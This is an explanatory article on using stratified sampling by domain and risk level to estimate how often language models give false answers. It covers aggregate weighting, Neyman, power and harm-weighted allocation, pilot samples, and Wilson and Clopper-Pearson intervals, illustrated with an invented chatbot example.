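# Stratified Sampling by Domain and Risk Level in Estimating Language Model Falsehoods

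## Falsehood rates, strata and weights

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they state is false. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations, and an audit estimates how often they happen. The auditor draws a set of queries, collects the model's answer to each, and has a person or a program grade every answer for false statements. Developers use the resulting rate to compare models, and a customer or regulator can check whether it exceeds a set limit.

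Stratified sampling is a method from survey statistics for choosing which answers to check. The auditor sorts all queries into groups, such as medicine, law, finance, current events and casual chat, and then samples each group separately. This gives a falsehood rate for each group and an overall rate, and it lets the auditor decide how many answers to check in each group. The overall rate depends on how the auditor defines the groups and how much weight each one gets.

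### What an audit counts

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with its GPT-5.2 models, describes a typical audit. OpenAI collected the models' answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, then had another language model with web access check the answers for factual errors. An automated grader like this makes large audits affordable, but its own mistakes affect the measured falsehood rate.

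In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) define a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. This definition is broader than falsehood because it also covers true statements with inadequate sources. They built a set of 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnoses, with a political consultant and a physician as the experts, and concluded that hallucination metrics are not valid unless experts take part in the early stages of building the data. Two subjects are weak evidence for a general rule, but the conclusion is plausible for a field like law, where a grader has to know whether a precedent still holds.

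The falsehood rate is the share of audited responses that contain at least one material false statement, meaning one that matters to the person who asked. The rate depends on how serious an error must be to count. In the GPT-5.2 audit, OpenAI counted responses with at least one major factual error, but in the later GPT-5.5 Instant audit, it counted responses with any factual error.

Some audits report a falsehood rate per claim, which is the share of individual factual statements that are wrong. Readers cannot compare this with a rate per response, even when both come from the same answers, because one answer can contain many claims.

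Models can rank differently by the share of their claims that are wrong than by the share of their responses that contain a major wrong claim. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of four models, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major wrong claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer, which gives each answer more chances to contain an error.

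### Why the choice of queries matters

A falsehood rate applies only to the kind of queries it was measured on. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, compact language models had a hallucination rate of 93% on TruthfulQA, a set of adversarial questions that invite a wrong answer; 74% on Natural Questions, which covers open-ended factual questions; and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, which is multiple choice. *HalluScan* labels the three sets as scientific, open-domain and commonsense, but the gap is probably due at least as much to difficulty and format as to subject, since picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one.

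Developers often deliberately test models on hard queries. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results on three sets of prompts: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and "high stakes" prompts. OpenAI cautions that these results do not reflect how common errors are in production. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it repeats the caution and says it expects error rates on user-flagged conversations to be much higher than in everyday use. Hard queries are still useful for checking whether a new model is better than the old one, because a test that the old model hardly ever fails cannot show an improvement.

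Estimating how often a user should expect a false answer requires queries that mirror real traffic. OpenAI used prompts of this sort for GPT-5.2. The result still depends on the mix of queries, because a system used mostly for small talk will look more accurate than the same system used in a law office.

### Domain, risk level and stratum

To describe the mixture, an auditor can sort queries by domain or risk level. The domain is the subject of a query, such as medicine, law, finance, current events or casual chat. The risk level rates how much harm a false answer could do, whatever the subject.

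A query's domain and its risk level are different things, although medicine and law sound serious and chat does not. Suppose a user chatting about her weekend asks whether she can take a sleeping pill on top of the cold tablets she had at lunch. A careless sorter might file the query under casual chat because of its tone, but its subject is medicine, and a false answer could put her in hospital. Another user asks what year a medieval court closed. His query belongs to law, but a false answer would do him no significant harm.

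OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant audit defines risk by subject, using difficult medical, legal and financial prompts as its high-stakes set. This is a workable shortcut, but a hard question about medieval courts could qualify for such a set while a question about whether a wild mushroom is edible might not. Voting questions also don't fit neatly into these subjects. Norman and colleagues cite documented answers that would send people to the polls on the wrong early-voting date, which could keep someone from voting.

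A stratum is one of the non-overlapping groups into which an auditor splits all queries before sampling, whether by domain or by risk level. NASS, the agricultural statistics service of the United States, likewise divides the land in each state into categories such as cultivated land and rangeland, and groups hog operators by the size of their operation, before selecting its samples. The course notes *Stratified Sampling* (2023) add that the strata together must make up the entire population, so every query belongs to exactly one stratum. An auditor may also combine domain and risk level. Five domains and three risk levels give fifteen strata, though each will be smaller and harder to measure.

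Many published breakdowns by subject do not meet these conditions. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used a language model to pick out prompts in five domains: business and marketing research, finance and tax, legal and regulatory matters, academic essays, and current events. With web browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five. But these domains leave out medicine and casual chat, and a student's essay on tax law could fit three of them. Readers cannot calculate an overall rate from those five numbers. Sorting prompts only after drawing them also leaves the number in each domain to chance.

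### The aggregate rate

With proper strata, an auditor can combine the separate rates into one. The aggregate rate is their weighted average:

P = Σ W_h p_h

The aggregate falsehood rate is P = Σ W_h p_h, where p_h is the falsehood rate in stratum h and W_h is that stratum's weight in the aggregate. The auditor multiplies each stratum's rate by its weight and adds up the products. The weights sum to 1. The usual weight is a stratum's share of real traffic, which corresponds to the formula W_h = N_h/N in the lecture notes *Stratified Samples* (2012), where N_h is the number of units in the stratum and N is the number in the whole population.

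The following invented example describes a general-purpose chatbot whose true falsehood rates are known. In practice, these rates are never known, so an auditor has to estimate each p_h from a sample.

| Domain (invented example) | Share of traffic, W_h | True falsehood rate, p_h | Contribution to P, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 70% | 1% | 0.70 |
| Current events | 15% | 4% | 0.60 |
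| Medicine | 6% | 8% | 0.48 |
| Finance | 6% | 6% | 0.36 |
| Law | 3% | 20% | 0.60 |
| All queries | 100% | | 2.74 |

The aggregate rate is 2.74%, so the system would pass a 3% ceiling set by a regulator or customer, even though 20% of its legal answers are false. The aggregate correctly gives the chance that an answer picked at random from all traffic is false, but it doesn't show the much higher rate for people who ask legal questions.

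The weights also matter when the sample does not follow the traffic. Suppose the auditor checks 200 answers from each domain, 1,000 in all. At the true rates, the sample would contain about 2 false answers in casual chat, 8 in current events, 16 in medicine, 12 in finance and 40 in law, for a total of 78, or 7.8%. This is the equal-weight average, in which each stratum counts the same regardless of its share of traffic. An auditor who reported it as the overall rate would overstate the frequency of falsehoods in real traffic almost threefold. Multiplying each domain's rate by its traffic share and adding the results gives an estimate of 2.74%.

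*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a study of what models report about their own behaviour, used category weights to estimate the hallucination rate. Human raters checked a sample that deliberately overrepresented rare categories, so a raw average would have given those categories too much influence.

### Three uses of stratification

An auditor could also skip the sorting and take a simple random sample, in which every query has the same chance of selection. In the invented example, such a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 30 legal ones, usually between 20 and 40. Stat Trek's *Stratified Random Sampling* gives three reasons to prefer strata, each addressing a different weakness of simple random sampling.

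NASS considers better precision the biggest gain from stratification. Legal answers are false far more often than the rest, so a random sample that happens to include 40 of them instead of 30 will put the aggregate falsehood rate nearly 0.2 percentage points too high on average. An auditor can remove this error by fixing the allocation, which is the number of audited answers drawn from each stratum. Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of traffic, so a sample of 1,000 answers has 700 from casual chat, 150 from current events, 60 each from medicine and finance, and exactly 30 from law. Sampling more heavily from strata where outcomes vary more can make the aggregate even more precise. SAS's *Introduction to Survey Sampling and Analysis Procedures* recommends strata whose members are as alike as possible in the characteristic under study, which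 for an audit means queries with a similar chance of a false answer.

**A usable rate for each stratum.** Thirty legal answers are enough for the aggregate rate, where law has little weight, but too few to estimate the legal rate reliably. The auditor would expect six false answers but could easily find three or ten, which would put the legal rate at 10% or 33%. A reliable legal rate requires more legal answers than sampling in proportion to traffic would supply. The auditor can get them by setting a sample floor, which is a minimum number of audited answers for every stratum, or by dividing the sample equally. With 200 answers per domain, the legal rate becomes much more precise, but casual chat loses 500 answers and the aggregate rate becomes somewhat less precise.

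A simple random sample of 100 answers has about a 5% chance of including no legal queries, and the auditor would then report on a system without having seen any of its worst answers. With 1,000 answers, that risk is negligible. Proportional allocation removes the risk in the smaller sample by reserving three places for law, but three answers are still far too few to estimate a legal falsehood rate.

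An auditor has to keep these uses apart, because a design that achieves one of them may fail at another. "We stratified by domain" could describe a sample with 200 legal answers or a sample with three. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, shows how to keep the uses apart, although it concerns memory rather than falsehood. It draws a proportional sample of user messages and computes every rate about the traffic from that sample alone. Only 40 of those messages depended on something from much earlier in the conversation, too few for good comparisons, so the paper adds 364 more of that kind. It uses the extra messages for comparisons but never to estimate how common such messages are. The paper identifies the sample behind every rate and says that a rate quoted without one "is not defined".

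## Sampling theory: dividing an audit among domains

After fixing the strata and their weights, an auditor has to decide how many answers to check in each stratum. Every check costs time and money, so survey statisticians treat the total as a fixed budget and look for the split that leaves the least uncertainty. They solved the basic problem in the 1920s and 1930s. Their solution suits the aggregate rate, but an auditor concerned mainly with a small domain such as law needs a different split.

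### The stratified estimate and its variance

In each stratum h, the auditor checks n_h answers and finds that some share of them, written p̂_h, contain a false statement. The estimate of the aggregate rate uses these measured shares in place of the true rates:

P̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

P̂ varies from one random draw to another. The variance measures this spread, and its square root, the standard error, is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points. In a large sample, the estimate is within one standard error of the true value about two times in three, and within two standard errors about 19 times in 20.

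To find the variance, score each answer 1 if it contains a false statement and 0 if it doesn't. A single score in stratum h has variance p_h(1 − p_h), and the average of n_h independent scores has a variance n_h times smaller. Multiplying that average by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h². Because the auditor samples each stratum separately, the variances then add up:

Var(P̂) = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

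The formula squares each domain's weight, W_h. In the invented example, casual chat has a factor of 0.7², or 0.49, and law has a factor of 0.03², or 0.0009, so even a very rough estimate of the legal rate adds little error to the aggregate.

*On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) gives a version of this formula with a correction for samples that include a large part of a stratum. The correction can be ignored in an audit of a thousand answers out of millions. Neyman also points out that the estimate requires no assumption about how outcomes vary within a stratum. It requires only some sampled units from every stratum, though a carelessly designed audit can leave a stratum unsampled.

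### Proportional allocation

A simple random sample of n answers has variance P(1 − P)/n. Under proportional allocation n_h = nW_h, which cancels one W_h in the stratified formula and leaves Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h)/n. An identity connects the two:

P(1 − P) = Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h (p_h − P)²

The first sum equals P − Σ W_h p_h² and is the variance within strata. The second equals Σ W_h p_h² − P² and is the variance between strata. Together they equal P − P². Proportional allocation removes only the variance between strata. Because that variance is never negative, proportional allocation is never less precise than a simple random sample from a large population, but it is more precise only if the falsehood rates differ among strata.

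In the invented example, the total variance of 0.02665 is the sum of 0.02529 within strata and 0.00136 between strata, so the variance between strata is about 5% of the total. With 1,000 answers, stratifying lowers the standard error of the aggregate from 0.52 to 0.50 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 1,054 answers to match it. The gain is small because most answers in every domain are true, so knowing an answer's domain does little to help predict whether it is false. Law accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, although it makes up only 3% of traffic.

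### Neyman allocation

An auditor can do better by moving answers to the strata where they reduce the variance most. Let S_h be the standard deviation of a single score in stratum h, which is the square root of p_h(1 − p_h). It is about 0.10 in casual chat and 0.40 in law. Now write a_h for W_h S_h and A for the sum of all the a_h. The variance splits into two terms:

Σ a_h²/n_h = A²/n + Σ n_h (a_h/n_h − A/n)²

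Expanding the square on the right confirms the equation. Only the last term depends on how the auditor divides the sample. It cannot be negative, and it is zero when a_h/n_h is the same in every stratum. That gives the best allocation for the aggregate:

n_h = n · W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k

The smallest possible variance is therefore (Σ W_h S_h)²/n. Neyman proves the result in much the same way, by splitting the variance into three terms and showing that only the middle one depends on how the sample is divided. The rule is named after him, although Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, credit it to a 1923 paper by Tschuprow.

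Under this rule, a stratum gets twice as many answers if it has twice the traffic or if its scores vary twice as much. If every domain had the same falsehood rate, S_h would be the same everywhere and Neyman allocation would match proportional allocation. The table compares four ways to divide 1,000 answers in the invented example.

| Design (invented example) | Casual chat | Current events | Medicine | Finance | Law | Standard error of aggregate, points | Standard error of law, points |
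|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 700 | about 150 | about 60 | about 60 | about 30 | 0.52 | about 7 |
| Proportional | 700 | 150 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 7.3 |
| Neyman | 492 | 208 | 115 | 101 | 85 | 0.45 | 4.3 |
| 200 per stratum | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.56 | 2.8 |

The Neyman row adds up to 1,001 because of rounding. Neyman allocation gives a variance 25% below that of the simple random sample, which would need about 1,330 answers to be as precise.

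None of the four designs is precise enough to show whether this chatbot meets a 3% ceiling. Its true rate is 2.74%, and even Neyman allocation could easily produce an estimate of 2.3% or 3.2%. The auditor would need about 12,000 answers for the gap between 2.74% and 3% to equal two standard errors.

### The best design for the aggregate is not the best for law

With 200 answers in every stratum, the legal rate is the most precise estimate in the table. The aggregate rate is the least precise because the casual answers alone produce 77% of its variance. Valliant and Gentle, in *An Application Of Mathematical Programming To Sample Allocation*, describe the same conflict in multipurpose surveys, where an allocation that is efficient for some estimates may be inefficient for others.

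Neyman allocation gives law 85 answers here instead of 30 because law's falsehood rate is high. The rule doesn't account for the harm a false legal answer can cause. If law's rate were 2%, it would get about 31 answers, however serious that harm might be.

Neyman saw a related danger in a Warsaw institute's survey of the Polish working class, where some strata were mostly workers and others had hardly any. He advised against always dropping the strata with a low share of workers, because such a stratum could still contain as many workers in total as the others, and their family conditions might be very different. Dropping a rare domain from an audit carries the same risk, since its answers may go wrong in ways that answers in other domains don't.

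### When some answers cost more to check

A lawyer's time costs more than that of someone checking small talk. Let c_h be the cost of grading one answer in stratum h, and suppose that the auditor has a fixed sum of money instead of a fixed number of answers. One more answer in stratum h lowers the variance by roughly W_h²S_h²/n_h² and costs c_h. At the best split, the reduction per unit of money is the same in every stratum, because otherwise the auditor could gain by moving money from one to another. Solving for n_h gives:

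n_h proportional to W_h S_h / √c_h

Suppose a legal answer costs 16 times as much to grade as an answer in any other domain. The rule divides by the square root of relative cost, which is 4 here, so the audit samples about 4 legal answers for every 100 from casual chat instead of about 17.

The Neyman sample in the table would cost as much as grading about 2,270 casual answers. Under the cost rule, the same budget pays for grading nearly 1,700 answers, of which about 890 are casual and 38 legal. The standard error of the aggregate drops from 0.45 to 0.37 points, but the standard error of the legal rate rises from 4.3 to 6.5. The rule makes the aggregate more precise by sampling less from domains that need expensive experts, where a false answer is often the most harmful.

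With an automated grader, an auditor can grade a large set of answers cheaply and pay experts to check only some of the verdicts. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) studies this arrangement for essays and other texts scored by a language model. Its estimate starts from the average machine score and corrects it by the average difference between human and machine scores in the checked sample, weighted by stratum.

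In this design, the relevant S_h is the standard deviation of that difference. A legal stratum full of false answers would need few expert checks if the grader caught nearly all of them, while a milder stratum would need many if the grader's errors were erratic. Mozer and colleagues split the gain from stratifying into two parts. The first comes from differences between strata in the grader's average error and is never negative. The second depends on how the auditor allocates the checks; it is close to zero under proportional allocation and can cancel the first if too few checks go to strata with erratic grading.

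### Designs that serve both aims

A sample floor is the simplest compromise. Suppose the auditor guarantees every domain 150 answers and allocates the rest by Neyman's rule. Medicine, finance and law get 150 each, current events gets 163 and casual chat gets 387. The standard error of the legal rate falls from 4.3 points under pure Neyman allocation to 3.3. The standard error of the aggregate rate rises only from 0.45 to 0.47 points, still lower than under proportional allocation.

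The floor raises the variance so little because variance changes slowly near its minimum. The last term in the Neyman derivation is a sum of squares, so small departures from the best split add very little to it.

Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, found the same pattern with Swiss data. They divided a sample of 10,000 people among 26 cantons, whose populations ranged from 15,000 to 1.23 million, and scored each design on a weighted sum of its squared errors. When they gave priority only to the cantonal estimates, requiring a minimum of 113 people per canton made the score at most 1.4% worse, except under the weights that most favoured large cantons, which made it 4% worse. Their estimates for small cantons also use data from the whole country, so the exact percentages do not apply to an audit that treats each domain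 separately.

Power allocation shifts answers towards small strata without setting a minimum for each stratum. In the simple version that Molefe and Clark use, each sample size is proportional to the stratum's size raised to an exponent between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 gives proportional allocation, 0 gives equal allocation, and ½ gives a square-root rule in which a stratum with 100 times the traffic gets 10 times the answers. With a well-chosen exponent, this rule was almost exactly as efficient as the optimal allocation on the Swiss data.

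In the invented example, the square-root rule gives 443, 205, 130, 130 and 92 answers in the table's order. Its standard errors are 0.45 points for the aggregate and 4.2 for law, about as good as Neyman's. The auditor also needs no prior idea of the falsehood rates. The rule does this well partly by luck, because the small domains in the example also have the high rates. If all five domains had the same rate, the aggregate's variance would be 28% higher under the square-root rule than under proportional allocation.

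Bankier's original power allocation (1988) also accounts for how much outcomes vary. As Keto and Pahkinen describe it, a stratum's sample is proportional to a measure of its size, raised to a chosen exponent, times its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). This suits incomes or retail sales but can work poorly for falsehood rates. A domain with few errors has a low mean, so its coefficient of variation is large. The coefficient is 9.9 for casual chat and 2.0 for law. With traffic as the measure of size and an exponent of ½, law would get only 28 of the 1,000 answers, fewer than under proportional allocation.

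Another approach is to set the precision first and then find the smallest sample that achieves it. Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012) do this in *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* using nonlinear programming, a numerical search under constraints. The user sets the largest acceptable coefficient of variation (here, the standard error divided by the rate) for each stratum's estimate and for the overall estimate. The search then finds the allocation that meets every limit with the fewest units.

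Keto and Pahkinen compared Neyman allocation with allocation by precision targets, drawing repeated samples of 112 from a register of 9,815 Finnish apartments for sale in 14 districts. Porvoo, the smallest district, received 2 of the 112 under Neyman allocation and 20 under the precision targets. With the larger share, the typical error for Porvoo fell from 16.5% to 10.1%, while the error for the whole register rose from 6.1% to 6.6%. An auditor faces the same trade-off between a small domain and the whole, although Keto and Pahkinen estimated all these totals with a model that shares information between districts.

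An auditor should state precision targets in percentage points rather than as coefficients of variation. In law, where the falsehood rate is 20%, a 15% limit on the coefficient of variation means a standard error of 3 points, which requires 178 answers. In casual chat, where the rate is 1%, the same limit means a standard error of 0.15 points, which requires 4,400 answers. Hardly anyone needs that much precision for casual chat. If the auditor instead asks for standard errors of at most 3 points in every domain and 0.5 points for the aggregate, about 875 answers are enough.

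| Design (invented example) | Total answers | Legal answers | Standard error of aggregate, points | Standard error of law, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 1,000 | 85 | 0.45 | 4.3 |
| Square-root rule | 1,000 | 92 | 0.45 | 4.2 |
| Floor of 150, rest by Neyman | 1,000 | 150 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| At most 3 points per domain and 0.5 overall | 875 | 178 | 0.50 | 3.0 |

The design with precision targets estimates the aggregate rate as precisely as a proportional sample of 1,000, and it more than halves the standard error of the legal rate with 125 fewer answers. It is probably the best choice for an auditor who has to report both rates, if the planning guesses about the falsehood rates are reasonable.

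### Allocation by harm

Floors and precision targets treat all domains alike. An auditor who thinks that a false medical answer matters more than a false answer about a film can build that into the allocation. Let L_h be a harm weight, meaning how much one false answer in stratum h counts compared with one in casual chat. The quantity to estimate is then total harm, Σ L_h W_h p_h, and the Neyman derivation goes through with L_h W_h in place of W_h:

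n_h proportional to L_h W_h S_h

With harm weights of 1 for casual chat, 2 for current events, 10 for medicine, 5 for finance and 10 for law, the 1,000 answers divide into about 144, 122, 337, 148 and 249, respectively. The standard error falls to 2.5 points for the legal rate and 1.5 for the medical rate, but rises to 0.66 for the aggregate rate. The harm weights affect only how many answers the auditor checks in each domain, and the aggregate rate is still calculated with the traffic weights.

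Harm weights are arbitrary, since nobody can show that a false legal answer is 10 times as bad as a false casual one rather than 5 or 20 times as bad. But leaving the weights out does not avoid the judgement. Neyman allocation gives every false answer a weight of 1, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong release date. An equal split also has implicit weights, because the harm rule would assign 200 answers to each domain if the weights were about 1, 2.4, 4.3, 4.9 and 5.8.

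Statistical agencies make similar judgements openly. Molefe and Clark weight each area by its population raised to a power that reflects priorities, because some of a survey's many users care about only one small area. A power of 0 makes all areas equally important, and Molefe and Clark consider a power of 1 a sensible compromise in many cases.

The standard errors are also fairly insensitive to the harm weights. If the auditor lowers law's weight from 10 to 5, its sample falls from 249 to 142 answers and its standard error rises to 3.4 points. With a weight of 20, law gets 398 answers and a standard error of 2.0 points. A fourfold difference in the harm weight therefore changes the standard error by a factor of about 1.7. The choice of weight does not bias any domain's estimated rate, because the answers within each domain are still a random sample.

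The objection is stronger in two situations. First, a developer could choose weights that steer the sample away from a domain where its model does badly, so the auditor should fix and publish the weights before sampling any answers. Second, priority weights without a minimum sample size for each stratum can leave some strata with almost no answers. Molefe and Clark cite a Canadian retail survey in which an allocation based on priority weights left one stratum with a coefficient of variation of 112%, meaning the standard error was larger than the estimate.

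### Planning without knowing the rates

Neyman's rule and its variants require S_h, which depends on the falsehood rate the audit is meant to measure. Rough guesses are often good enough. If the auditor believes the legal rate is 10% when it is 20%, law gets 65 answers instead of 85, and the standard error of the aggregate stays at 0.45 points. The wrong guess has a limited effect because S_h is calculated with a square root, so halving the rate lowers S_h only from 0.4 to 0.3.

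Guesses can come from an earlier audit of a similar model, an automated grader or any other measure that tracks the outcome. If the measure tracks the outcome poorly, Neyman allocation can lose its advantage. To estimate apartment prices, Keto and Pahkinen planned their samples using floor area, which had a correlation of 0.67 with price. Neyman allocation based on floor area gave a typical error of 6.07% for the whole register, slightly worse than the 5.97% under proportional allocation. Some of this may be because they used model-based estimates, while Neyman's rule assumes direct ones.

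A pilot sample measures the outcome itself. Neyman recommended a "preliminary enquiry" to estimate the spread within each stratum, and the Warsaw survey adjusted its allocation this way. He warned that a wrong adjustment can make the estimate less precise than it would be under proportional sampling. He advised sampling in proportion to stratum size when a survey covers many unrelated questions, or when nobody yet knows which ones will matter.

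Falsehood audits are especially vulnerable to misleading pilots because errors are rare. If a pilot finds no false answers in a stratum, the estimated S_h is zero and Neyman's rule allocates no further answers to that stratum. Suppose the auditor in the invented example starts with 20 answers per domain. The chance of finding no false answers is 82% in casual chat, 44% in current events, 29% in finance, 19% in medicine and 1% in law. About 94% of such pilots will find no false answers in at least one domain.

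Casual chat, which contributes 0.70 points to the aggregate, is the domain most likely to show no false answers in the pilot. If its estimated rate stayed at zero, the audit would report about 2.0% instead of 2.74%. The reported standard error would also be too small, because the formula assigns zero variance to a stratum with no observed errors. Law is at less risk because its rate is high, but a smaller pilot with 10 legal answers would have an 11% chance of finding no false ones.

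An auditor can avoid an estimate of zero by adding one imaginary false answer and one imaginary true answer to each stratum before calculating S_h. A pilot of 20 answers with none false then counts as 1 false answer in 22, or 4.5%. This overstates the rate in casual chat, but checking too many casual answers is far less harmful than checking none.

Adaptive allocation extends the pilot idea by updating S_h throughout the audit and drawing each new batch of answers from the strata where it seems most useful. In theory, this should approach the Neyman optimum. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) tested adaptive allocation on translations that experts had already scored for errors. They treated each document as a stratum, sampled 5% to 50% of the scores, and measured how far the estimated average fell from the true one.

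Compared with random sampling, proportional allocation reduced the average error by 8% for English–German and 14% for Chinese–English. Neyman's rule, with spreads estimated from automatic quality scores, increased the error by about 25% and 23%. An adaptive version that estimated the spreads from the human scores collected so far increased it by 35% and 44%. Saldías and colleagues note that the rule concentrates the sample heavily on strata with a high estimated variance, which is harmful when the estimates are wrong. They tried several ways of smoothing the estimates, and none beat proportional allocation.

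Their strata were tiny, at about ten sentences or passages per document, so estimates of the spread based on a few scores could be badly wrong. An audit with five domains and hundreds of answers in each should do much better. The result is still evidence against adaptive designs with many small strata, such as fifteen combinations of domain and risk level.

Adaptive allocation can also bias the estimated rates. A domain that by chance shows few false answers early on gets fewer further checks, so its low estimate tends to go uncorrected, while a domain whose early rate is high by chance gets more checks, which tend to correct it. If the auditor pools all the answers, the estimates are therefore too low on average. The auditor can prevent this by fixing in advance how much each batch counts towards a domain's rate and including answers from every domain in every batch.

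A compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation limits the damage from a wrong guess. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* studies linear mixes of the two and proves that designs near the best one perform almost as well. Its simulations with a business survey show that the common choice of going exactly halfway is not always the most effective. In the invented example, the halfway point gives a standard error of 0.46 points for the aggregate, which keeps about 80% of Neyman allocation's improvement over proportional allocation.

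The same reasoning suggests using two floors instead of one, so that each domain gets at least 150 answers and at least half of its proportional share. If a pilot found no false answers in casual chat, that domain would still get 350 of the 1,000 answers. Current events would get 200 and the others 150 each. The standard error of the aggregate would be 0.47 points, about the same as with an accurate pilot.

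## Sampling theory: what a small stratum can show

In the invented example, a proportional sample contains 30 legal answers, and six of them are false. The estimated rate is therefore 20%, but a domain with a true rate of 10% or 35% could produce the same result. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. If the auditor repeated the audit many times, a 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of the repeats. Statisticians call this percentage the interval's coverage.

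### Why the usual interval fails

The usual method, known as the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. For six false answers in 30, the method gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 34.3% for the rate of false answers.

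The formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so it works poorly when errors are few. If the auditor finds no false answers, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the sample can't show that the domain has no errors. With one to three false answers in 30, the lower limit falls below zero.

Suppose the auditor checks 200 answers from a casual stratum in which 1% of answers are false. About 13% of such samples contain no false answers, and the 95% Wald interval then misses the true rate, so its actual coverage is about 86.5%. For 30 legal answers with a true rate of 20%, coverage is 94.6%. The number of false answers in a sample can therefore matter more than the number of answers checked. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* also reports that the Wald interval can be very inaccurate near 0% or 100%, even in large samples.

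*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the model's true accuracy uniformly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same answers, also covered it too rarely. The paper adds that a benchmark's large total size does not justify using the Wald interval on its small sub-tasks. Likewise, 30 legal answers are still a small sample when the full evaluation has 1,000 answers.

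### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval asks which true rates p would make the observed rate unsurprising. It calculates the standard error from each candidate p instead of from p̂, and keeps every p that satisfies:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving this quadratic for p gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

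The limits always stay between 0% and 100%, and the interval keeps a positive width when the auditor finds no errors.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For six false answers in 30, it runs from 7.7%, the rate at which six or more false answers would occur 2.5% of the time, to 38.6%, the rate at which six or fewer would. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than that coverage requires.

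| False legal answers | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 5.7% to 34.3% | 9.5% to 37.3% | 7.7% to 38.6% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% |
| 40 of 200 | 14.5% to 25.5% | 15.0% to 26.1% | 14.7% to 26.2% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the Clopper-Pearson interval because it is narrower and has good coverage. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for a single true-or-false rate, based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. But Clopper-Pearson is the better choice when an auditor must guarantee the stated confidence, for example when certifying a system against a legal limit.

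A small sample can show that a domain's rate of false answers is high much more easily than it can show that the rate is low. If the true rate in law were 3%, the chance of six or more false answers in 30 would be about 1 in 4,300. Even four would be strong evidence that the rate exceeds 3%, and a sample of 30 from a domain with a true rate of 20% would contain at least four about 88% of the time.

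Both intervals assume that the answers are independent. Thirty answers about the same tenancy law contain less information than 30 on unrelated legal questions, because one misunderstanding could make many of them wrong. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related clusters, only intervals from a model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

### How many faultless answers are enough

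If a domain has a true falsehood rate p, the chance that n sampled answers contain no falsehoods is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample has no falsehoods, the 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 30 answers, that limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. It is lower than the two-sided limits in the table because it is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk on the upper side.

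To show that a rate is below 1%, the auditor needs enough faultless answers to make such a run unlikely at a true rate of 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that a domain's rate of false answers is below 1%, an auditor needs at least 299 sampled answers with no errors. This test is strict, because a domain with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. A larger sample can allow for errors, with one false answer acceptable in 473 and two in 628. The auditor must choose the sample size in advance, because extending the sample after each failure would give a domain with too many false answers extra chances to pass.

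With five domains, five separate 95% limits have up to a 23% chance that at least one is wrong. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk equally, leaving 1% for each domain:

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2

Each domain then needs 459 answers with no errors, or 2,295 in all. The Bonferroni correction is only slightly conservative here, because the strata have separate samples. The Šidák correction, which is exact for independent samples, would still require 457 answers per domain. Arawjo considers Bonferroni too conservative when comparisons share test items, because their errors are then strongly related.

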